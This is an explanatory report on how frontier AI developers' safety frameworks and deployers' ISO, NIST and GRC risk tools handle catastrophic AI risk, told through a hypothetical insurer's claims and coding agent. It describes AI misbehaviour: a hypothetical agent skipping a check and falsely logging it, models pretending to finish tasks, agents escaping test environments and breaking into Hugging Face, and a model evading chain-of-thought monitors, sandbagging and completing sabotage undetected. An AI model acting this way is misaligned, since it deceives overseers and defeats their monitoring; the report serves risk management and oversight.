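# Frontier AI Catastrophic Risk in Enterprise Risk Management

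## Developers, deployers and the two ways of managing AI risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer expert questions and, as agents, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe. The many other organisations that use the models, known as deployers, have different tools: standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software, which records a firm's systems, risks and controls, and the evidence for those controls.

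Deployers far outnumber developers. Brookings estimated in *What is California's AI safety law* that five to eight companies fall under SB 53, the law on frontier models that California passed in September 2025. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey in May and June 2026. Forty per cent of respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more reported that their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. The survey defined an agent as a system that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow by itself. The figures cover agents built on any foundation model, so they somewhat overstate how many firms run agents on frontier models.

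### An insurer and its suppliers

In a hypothetical but realistic example, an insurer worth $200 million uses a frontier model as an agent with two jobs. The agent writes and repairs code for the insurer's own systems, and it handles claims by reading the documents, checking them against the policy and drafting a decision or a payment. It completes 100,000 tasks a month, or about 3,300 a day.

Up to four parties are involved when an insurer uses a frontier model in paying a claim. The frontier developer trains the model, tests it and decides whether to release it and on what terms. A cloud reseller, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) with its Bedrock service, runs the model on its own machines and sells access. A software company may build a product on the model, such as a claims tool with its own screens, instructions and links to the payment system. The insurer is a deployer because it uses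 another company's model in its own work. The software company is also a deployer because it puts another company's model into its product, and for the insurer it is one more supplier between itself and the developer.

Some of these layers may be missing. For example, the insurer could buy access directly from the developer and write the claims tool itself. One firm can also fill several roles. Google trains models, sells access to them through its cloud business and builds products on them.

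The EU's AI Act uses other words for some of these roles. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market, or into service, under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A "downstream provider" builds a model into a system, whether the model is its own or comes from someone else under contract. Resellers fit these definitions least well, because a "distributor" makes an AI *system* available, and a bare model behind an interface is arguably not yet a system. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded* that an organisation must work out its role separately for each system or model. If the insurer builds its own claims agent and runs it under its own name, it may be the provider of that agent, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own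 use, but only the deployer of a coding assistant it bought ready-made.

How the insurer gets the model matters as much as who sells it. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The host can filter requests, watch for misuse, close an account or replace the model overnight. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, note that copying and modification outside controlled settings make misuse harder to prevent and trace. The two terms overlap because a cloud company can host an open-weight model. The customer then rents it like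 any other hosted model, still without the developer's involvement. The insurer in the example uses a hosted model that its developer has not released for download. If the insurer instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would have to supply the filters and monitoring itself.

### Catastrophic risk, dangerous capabilities and scheming

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic damage. SB 53 puts numbers on it. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

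- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

One example is a model that guides a small group through making and releasing a pathogen that kills hundreds of people. The law excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

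Most of the risks that worry the insurer's managers are not catastrophic by this measure. If the claims agent wrongly paid out $200 million, the insurer would go out of business, but the loss would be only a fifth of the statutory figure and would involve none of the listed acts.

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could enable catastrophic harm. Even a task as mild-looking as repairing a security hole in the insurer's claims portal requires the coding agent to recognise the hole and understand how an attacker would use it. A model that is good enough at this could help someone mount a major cyberattack on a hospital network or a power company. The model has this capability whatever the insurer asks it to do. For a catastrophe to happen, a person or a model must also use the capability to cause harm, and safeguards must fail to stop it. (A safeguard is any measure that reduces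 the risk from a model, such as a misuse filter or restricted access.) Developers already act on dangerous capabilities before anyone has proved them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out in testing that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, defines it in *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) as covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers their tracks. A trader who does this well looks more successful than an honest one and just as lawful to an outside observer.

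One overpaid claim can show how scheming differs from error and misuse. Suppose the insurer pays twice for the same storm-damaged roof. If the agent mistook two emails about the roof for two separate claims, that is an ordinary error, and anyone who checks the file can see it. If an employee told the agent to approve the second payment so that the employee could split the money with the policyholder, that is misuse, and the bad aim is the employee's. But suppose training has left the agent with a drive to close claims quickly. It has worked out that auditors look for a duplicate check, so it skips the check and writes in the file that it made one. This is scheming, even though it involves only a few thousand dollars, because the agent hid what it did and neither the insurer nor the developer wanted it to skip checks for speed.

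Real cases are often harder to classify. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the most common failures in deployed models were simple deceptions, such as pretending to have finished a task. A model that does this might be concealing a goal, or it might just be repeating a habit that training rewarded. Other agents do damage without hiding anything, since an agent can pursue a legitimate goal by means that its user never imagined. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), written after a run of incidents in which agents got out of test environments, stresses that in several of them the models had exploited an accidental opening and had no malicious objective.

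Distinguishing scheming from error and employee dishonesty matters because the remedies differ. A firm can correct an error and test for it next time, and it can take away a dishonest employee's access. But it cannot easily tell whether it has corrected scheming. OpenAI says of its own training against scheming that if the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have dropped its hidden aim or learned to conceal it better, and the two look the same from outside. Apollo Research contrasts scheming with open misalignment, which people can see and therefore fix.

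### What each system is for

Developers use a frontier safety framework to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe anywhere, either by its own action or by enabling someone else to cause one. The framework sets out how the developer will test its most advances models, the level at which a dangerous capability requires stronger safeguards (the capability threshold), and what the developer will do if a model reaches that level. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most of the frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. Because the assessment covers the model itself, the developer has to consider both an insurer and a terrorist cell as possible users and plan for the terrorist cell.

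A management standard is used to judge whether an organisation has the risks of its own activities under control. The general standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 apply this approach to AI. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation specifies why it is developing a system, who has a stake in it and in what setting it will run. In a firm like the insurer, much of this work is recorded in a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner, score, controls and review date.

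The two approaches treat very large harms differently. The worst possible outcome on the insurer's risk register is its own ruin, a loss of $200 million. If an attacker hijacked the coding agent and used it to do $5 billion of damage to other companies, the resulting lawsuits would also ruin the insurer. On a scale from "negligible" to "threatens the firm's survival", the two events can get the same score, although the second is 25 times as large.

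Firms are not obliged to score risk this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ISO 31000 with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives Guide 51 priority in its own analysis because protecting life is the main objective with frontier AI. An insurer could choose to do the same.

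Ziosi and colleagues raise a second difficulty, which is harder to fix simply by choosing to. Most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models and address narrow AI, meaning systems that do one job. A fraud-scoring program's intended use covers nearly everything it can do, but the intended use of the insurer's agent, claims and code, covers only a small part of what the model can do. A review that starts from the intended use misses the rest. Developers' frameworks, in turn, do not yet fully align with international risk management standards, as Bengio and colleagues observe, though SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they incorporate those standards.

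### Who knows what

Each side also lacks facts that the other has. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues stress that much of this stays undisclosed. The insurer knows its own business, and only the deployer can say what an agent might do in its systems and how quickly staff could stop it. TechTarget argues that once a company has connected an agent to its databases, code and financial software, it must know both of these things as well as whether the model was safe in testing.

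| Fact | The insurer | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, problems during development, internal test results | Sees what the developer publishes | Holds them |
| Abilities of stronger, unreleased models | No view | Holds them |
| Misuse attempts by other customers | No view | Sees what its monitoring catches |
| Prompts and outputs of the insurer's own tasks | Has them if it keeps them | Depends on contract and settings |
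| What the agent changed in the insurer's systems | Holds the action log | At most sees the agent's requests |
| Systems and payment limits within the agent's reach | Sets them | No view unless someone tells it |
| Whether a claim decision was right | Learns it, sometimes months later | No view unless someone tells it |

The action log in the table is the record of what the agent did, including its tool calls, file changes and messages.

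The row on prompts and outputs is simplified. On Bedrock, whether the developer of a hosted model sees the traffic depends on the model and on a setting. AWS states in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that developers generally cannot see what customers send or receive. *Data retention* describes an exception, a mode that lets Bedrock keep this data and share it with the model's developer. Certain models are available only to customers who accept that mode. Customers can also choose a mode in which AWS neither stores requests and responses nor passes them on. A privacy officer at the insurer would have good reason to prefer this mode, since claims files contain medical records. But if the agent then does something alarming, the developer will have no transcript to examine, and nobody else will have one unless the insurer has kept its own log.

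The insurer, meanwhile, depends on protections it cannot inspect. The developer's misuse filter is an inherited control, which a firm relies on but its supplier operates. The insurer can record in its GRC software that the filter exists, but it mostly has to trust the developer's testing of whether the filter works against a skilled attacker.

So the people best placed to see an agent misbehave in real work often cannot recognise what the behaviour means or change the model. Could the insurer's staff notice a dangerous capability, or scheming, while working on ordinary claims and code? If so, whom could they tell, what would the developer tell them in return, and what does the law require of each side? The answers depend first on how a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release as it stands.

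## How a frontier safety framework reaches a decision

A developer uses a frontier safety framework to get from a list of feared harms to a decision about one model. Before setting any thresholds, the developer picks the kinds of harm to watch for and works out how a model could contribute to each (the threat model). After the tests and any added safeguards, someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough, and someone senior has to approve the release. OpenAI took its GPT-6 Astra model through all these steps for cyberattacks in August and September 2026 and published much of its reasoning.

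### Choosing a threshold

OpenAI wrote the first version of its framework in December 2023, before any model came close to the levels it defined. The company wanted a plan ready for models with strong biological, chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, as it explains in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that has reached Critical needs safeguards that do this during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The stricter rule makes sense because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even on its developer's own network.

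A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

*Path to Astra* (2026) sets out OpenAI's threat model for Astra, in which this capability could lead to severe harm in two ways. A criminal could use the model to build an attack, or the model could take an unauthorised and harmful action without any malicious user. These routes need different defences, because a filter that blocks criminals would not stop the insurer's coding agent from breaking into a supplier's server to get a file it needed for a legitimate task.

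### Testing Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Several developers had also acted without waiting for proof in 2025, over biological weapons.

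Firmer evidence came only on 1 September. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate work with experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as its hardened browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

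But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples come from a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. Someone had to judge that success on these few implied success on many others. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in February 2026 with its threshold for automated AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

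Testers can also miss a capability because they fail to draw it out. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under a framework and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best one. OpenAI reported Astra's results under the looser access given to approved security users, which gives a better idea of what an attacker could do after getting past the default safeguards.

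### Safeguards and the risk that remains

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. On the company's jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick a model into complying, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Classifiers (programs that screen the traffic) and later detection of abusive accounts have to catch the requests that the model fails to refuse. OpenAI also makes the model more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk.

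To test whether its models would take harmful actions themselves, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, earlier that summer. It gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that check Astra's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and can stop a task.

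Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a weakness in that second layer. Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it asked for evasion, and that Astra otherwise breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the two layers are not fully independent, because if Astra's good behaviour around the bait were an act, the monitors would have to detect this partly from reasoning that Astra can control.

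*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how OpenAI weighs such evidence. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

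OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and released the model on 3 September. Neither of its September posts gives a probability of severe harm or a level of risk at which OpenAI would have withheld the model, so outsiders can follow the steps but can't check the final judgement against a stated limit.

The process took OpenAI time and computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the threshold, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in.

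OpenAI continued to review Astra after its release. On 22 September, it updated some of the alignment tests in Astra's system card, the public document on the model's testing and safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. A customer who read the card only on release day would have missed both changes.

### From thresholds to safety cases

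The events of August also led OpenAI to consider safeguards beyond its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, and OpenAI spoke of bringing its safeguards together across training and deployment.

In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about a system's risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and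 again before release to customers.

A safety case requires more of the developer than a capability test does, because the developer has to explain why the test result deserves trust. A model that fails to build an exploit passes the capability test, even if the testers were unskilled. In a safety case for Astra, the developer would have to explain why the model's good behaviour around the bait is reassuring when the model can sometimes evade its monitors.

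### Tiered access

A developer can also release one model on different terms to different customers. This is useful in cybersecurity, where the skills needed to fix a vulnerability also help attackers. If every customer had the same access, the developer would have to either deny these capabilities to defenders, such as a hospital's security team, or make them available to criminals as well.

OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model would reach paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days".

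Anthropic gives its tiers separate names. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, announced in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The insurer would probably get Fable, and a security firm that tests the insurer's network might get Mythos.

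In these tiers, checks on the customer partly replace the filters that apply to everyone else. When Anthropic planned its tiered system in 2024, it proposed to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use, and it called this vetting a "compensating control". The protection is only as good as the vetting and the customer's own security. Someone who stole a login from an approved firm would get the abilities that the developer had tried to restrict.

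Tiering also affects ordinary customers. If the insurer asks its agent to fix a security hole in the claims portal, the agent may refuse a step that a less restricted version would carry out. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intends in the long run.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
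| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Levels | Four capability or usage thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

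Astra's cyber results would not have crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings
- automation of research in key fields, starting with AI itself.

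The biology side of the split between Fable and Mythos fits the policy well, since Anthropic plans to exempt trusted users from some filters under the policy's first threshold. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the cyber side of the split must have another basis. Anthropic says that it handles risks outside the policy in other ways, including through its Usage Policy, and it can add further threats to its risk assessments.

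Anthropic has also changed how it treats thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of its policy, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that approach with one that separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a reasonable worry, but every other developer could use the same argument to justify continuing. Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

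Anthropic's policy now depends heavily on Risk Reports, which the company commits to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, plus any internal models that pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic has to describe its threat models, test results and safeguards, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide what to do about the models. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

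A Risk Report requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated AI research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't properly assess its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their comments may arrive after the company has acted.

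Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes as levels at which a model could pose severe risks unless the developer takes further measures. In a post on the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment that begins with early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company must approve a safety case before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary.

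In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that a model at one of these levels gets a proportionate assessment and safeguards before its capabilities become critical. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. OpenAI's High level similarly gives the company a point at which to act before a model becomes as capable as Astra.

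### Where misalignment comes in

All three developers consider misalignment, but they link it to different things. OpenAI treated it as one of Astra's two routes to cyber harm, so a scheming model with weak cyber skills would not have triggered the same response. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses its legal duties in California and the EU, partly fills this gap because it extends in some cases to internal models that could get around oversight.

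Anthropic has a threshold for misalignment itself, which depends on both how people use a model and what it can do. A model crosses the threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is good enough at pursuing goals and hiding its actions that it could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The insurer's agent also has sensitive access, but scheming to falsify a claims file falls well below the threshold because it would not raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

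In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews to models that might resist human attempts to shut them down or control them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025). The company ties much of this work to models that are good at AI research. Its post, as quoted by the third-party site AI for Less Suffering, notes that large-scale internal use of such models can also be risky.

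### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Naver and NVIDIA. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation, reasons and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

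| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Governance is the strongest area when judged by the best practices, probably because companies can borrow audit committees and risk officers from other industries, but the typical company is about equally weak in every area. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks not listed in advance, and all scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their measures against loss of control were mostly research plans. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail.

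These scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. For example, much of OpenAI's work on Astra, such as the bait tests, appeared in posts about the model. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-authored the study. Readers who think aviation is a poor model for AI will care less about the low totals. But the finding about acceptable risk fits the Astra case closely, because "sufficiently minimized" is the sort of unmeasurable phrase that Stelling and colleagues criticise.

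All three developers have changed or added to their rules since the study appeared. Anthropic's provisions for outside review address the lack of independent oversight, and its requirement for extra approval somewhat limits the use of competitors' behaviour to justify a decision. But Anthropic has also dropped its earlier commitment to pause, which is a step backward by the study's criteria because they favour firm commitments to stop. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels should catch known dangers sooner but would not help with dangers nobody has listed.

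### What deployers are asked for and promised

Anthropic's policy imposes almost no direct requirements on deployers. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, and Anthropic plans to detect and act on breaches of its Usage Policy. The policy's main provisions don't require deployers to report worrying events. Anthropic's reporting channel is for its own staff and covers breaches of the policy itself, so an engineer at the insurer who saw the coding agent do something alarming would need to report it some other way.

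In return, deployers can read the public Risk Reports, and Anthropic commits to publishing a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also promises to keep its safeguards in line with its latest report or disclose noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. The policy doesn't promise to warn customers individually, and reports can be up to six months apart, so the insurer could keep listing a misuse filter as an inherited control for months after Anthropic had changed it.

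OpenAI commits to publish its findings with each frontier release, and with Astra it also told customers that its monitors may stop legitimate tasks by mistake, including long-running tasks and those with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. For customers who connect their own software through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task stops.

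The insurer's claims agent would use that interface. If the monitors wrongly stopped one task in 10,000, then at 3,300 tasks a day this would happen about once every three days, perhaps with a claim half-processed and a payment already drafted. Staff would need a way to find the unfinished claim and work out whether the monitor had made a mistake or caught a real problem.

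## How ISO, NIST and GRC software process an AI risk

The insurer's risk team would handle a half-processed claim much as it handles a flooded data centre or a dishonest employee. It would decide how serious the problem is, choose a remedy, put someone in charge of it and check later whether it worked. Many firms organise this work around ISO 31000.

### The ISO 31000 cycle

ISO 31000 describes a cycle that an organisation repeats for as long as it faces a risk. For example, the insurer could apply the cycle to the risk that its agent pays the same claim twice.

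Staff first establish the context by writing down what the agent is for, which systems it can reach, who depends on it and how much loss the firm will accept, in this case $100,000 a year in duplicate payments. They then identify what could cause a duplicate, such as two emails about one roof, or a monitor that stops a task after the payment has gone out but before the agent has updated the file. In the analysis, they estimate how often duplicates will happen and what they will cost. If 60,000 of the agent's monthly tasks are claims, and one in 20,000 of those ends in a duplicate payment of $5,000, the insurer makes three duplicate payments a month and loses $180,000 a year.

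Evaluation means comparing that estimate with the limit. The estimated loss is over the limit, so the insurer has to treat the risk. It might hold any second payment on a policy within 30 days until a person has reviewed it. If this caught two-thirds of the duplicates, the residual risk would be $60,000 a year, which is within the limit. Staff would still have to monitor the risk, because a new version of the model could immediately make the one-in-20,000 figure wrong.

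ISO 31000 also lets an organisation treat a risk by transferring it to someone else or accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both options from their work on frontier AI because neither reduces the harm. This hardly matters for duplicate payments, where only the insurer loses money. But if the coding agent shut down a hospital's network, a cyber insurance policy would pay legal bills without reducing the harm to patients.

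ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same cycle to AI. It adds guidance on common sources of AI risk, such as opaque models and a high degree of automation, and on what to assess at each point in a system's life. For example, the insurer would assess its agent before a trial and again before letting it make real payments.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the ISO risk standards with the frameworks of five frontier developers. The standards are clearer about responsibility, which they assign to top management, and about how to translate test results into likelihood and severity. The developers' frameworks often leave that translation implicit, as OpenAI did with Astra. However, some of the frameworks include procedures for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers. The standards also change slowly. ISO reviews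 them every five years, whereas OpenAI changed Astra's system card twice in the month after release.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An outside auditor can certify a firm against ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The certificate covers the firm's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures, internal audits and management reviews through which it runs its AI work. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain only guidance, so auditors don't certify firms against them.

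The auditor checks whether the firm meets the standard's requirements and follows its own procedures, within a scope the firm has defined. The auditor does not test whether the model can build a cyberattack. In principle, two insurers could hold the same certificate even if one bought Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards, and the other ran an open-weight model with no misuse filter, as long as each had assessed its choice and kept the required records.

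An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, and a firm has to justify leaving any out. One control requires a process to ensure that what suppliers provide fits the firm's approach to responsible AI. Another requires the firm to divide responsibilities among itself, its suppliers, partners and customers. The insurer would therefore need to record who filters misuse, who keeps the action log and who handles a change of model. The certificate doesn't bind the developer, which can decline to answer the insurer's questions.

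The requirement for an impact assessment comes closer to covering catastrophic risk. The firm must consider what its AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. An assessor at the insurer would probably think first of unfairly rejected claims. A more imaginative assessor could include an attacker who hijacks the coding agent and uses it to attack a hospital. But the standard doesn't mention this kind of event or set a level of harm at which the insurer must stop.

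The firm needs a plan for telling users of its AI system about incidents, and it must give affected people a way to report harm. For the insurer, the users are claims staff and the affected people are policyholders. The incident controls do not require the firm to notify the model's developer, though guidance attached to the standard suggests asking a supplier to correct a component that is not working as intended.

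### NIST's four functions and its profile for generative AI

NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its rules and decides who is accountable. Under Map, it describes how it will use a system and what could go wrong in that setting. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers decisions about which risks to reduce, avoid or accept. These functions overlap heavily with ISO's cycle, so a firm that follows one can reuse most of its paperwork for the other.

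NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, applies the four functions to models that produce text, images and code. It lists 12 risks, which range from made-up facts and privacy breaches to easier cyberattacks. The first on the list is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The profile has more than 200 suggested actions, and about 30 of them carry a CBRN tag. NIST leaves each organisation to work out which actions apply to it, but a deployer could carry out at least these:

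| Suggested action | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|
| "Identify and document foreseeable illegal uses or applications of the GAI system" | List what an employee or outsider could try to get from the agent |
| "Verify that systems properly handle queries" that may lead to misuse, including weapons creation | Send test requests through the claims inbox and record whether the agent refuses |
| "Regularly evaluate GAI system vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures" | Repeat the tests with known jailbreaks after each model change |
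| Set up "warning systems" that detect use in a new domain | Raise an alert if the claims agent starts answering chemistry questions |
| "Engage in due diligence to analyze GAI output" for CBRN content, among other things | Screen a sample of the agent's 100,000 monthly tasks |
| "Devise a plan to halt development or deployment" if the risk is unacceptable | Decide who can switch the agent off and how staff would then handle claims |

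These actions are all sensible, and most are cheap, but they concern the insurer's own agent. If the agent refuses a test request about nerve gas, the insurer learns something about the refusal training and the filters, but very little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. The developer's system card is usually the best public evidence of what the model could do. The profile suggests reading system cards for third-party models, but this action has no CBRN tag, so a compliance officer who searched for that tag would miss it.

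The profile is also out of date. In 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave would-be biological attackers little more help than a search engine. Within a year, developers were taking precautions in case their models could give more help than that with biological weapons. NIST also deliberately left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems, and its list of 12 risks does not include scheming.

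### NIST's work in 2026

NIST published the framework in January 2023 for voluntary use and is now revising it, according to the agency's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. It has also begun several projects on agents and critical infrastructure. Its newer documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The term "SI agents" includes the sort of agent that the insurer runs.

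The infrastructure project started in April with a concept note. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, plan a profile for operators who use AI in office computing, the technology that runs physical equipment, and industrial control systems. The profile would be more useful to a power company than to an insurer.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out work on voluntary guidelines and shared protocols for agents, and on ways to establish an agent's identity. Establishing identity would help the insurer prove which agent had approved a payment, and for whom. NIST has also drafted a classification of attacks on agents and is taking comments on it until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

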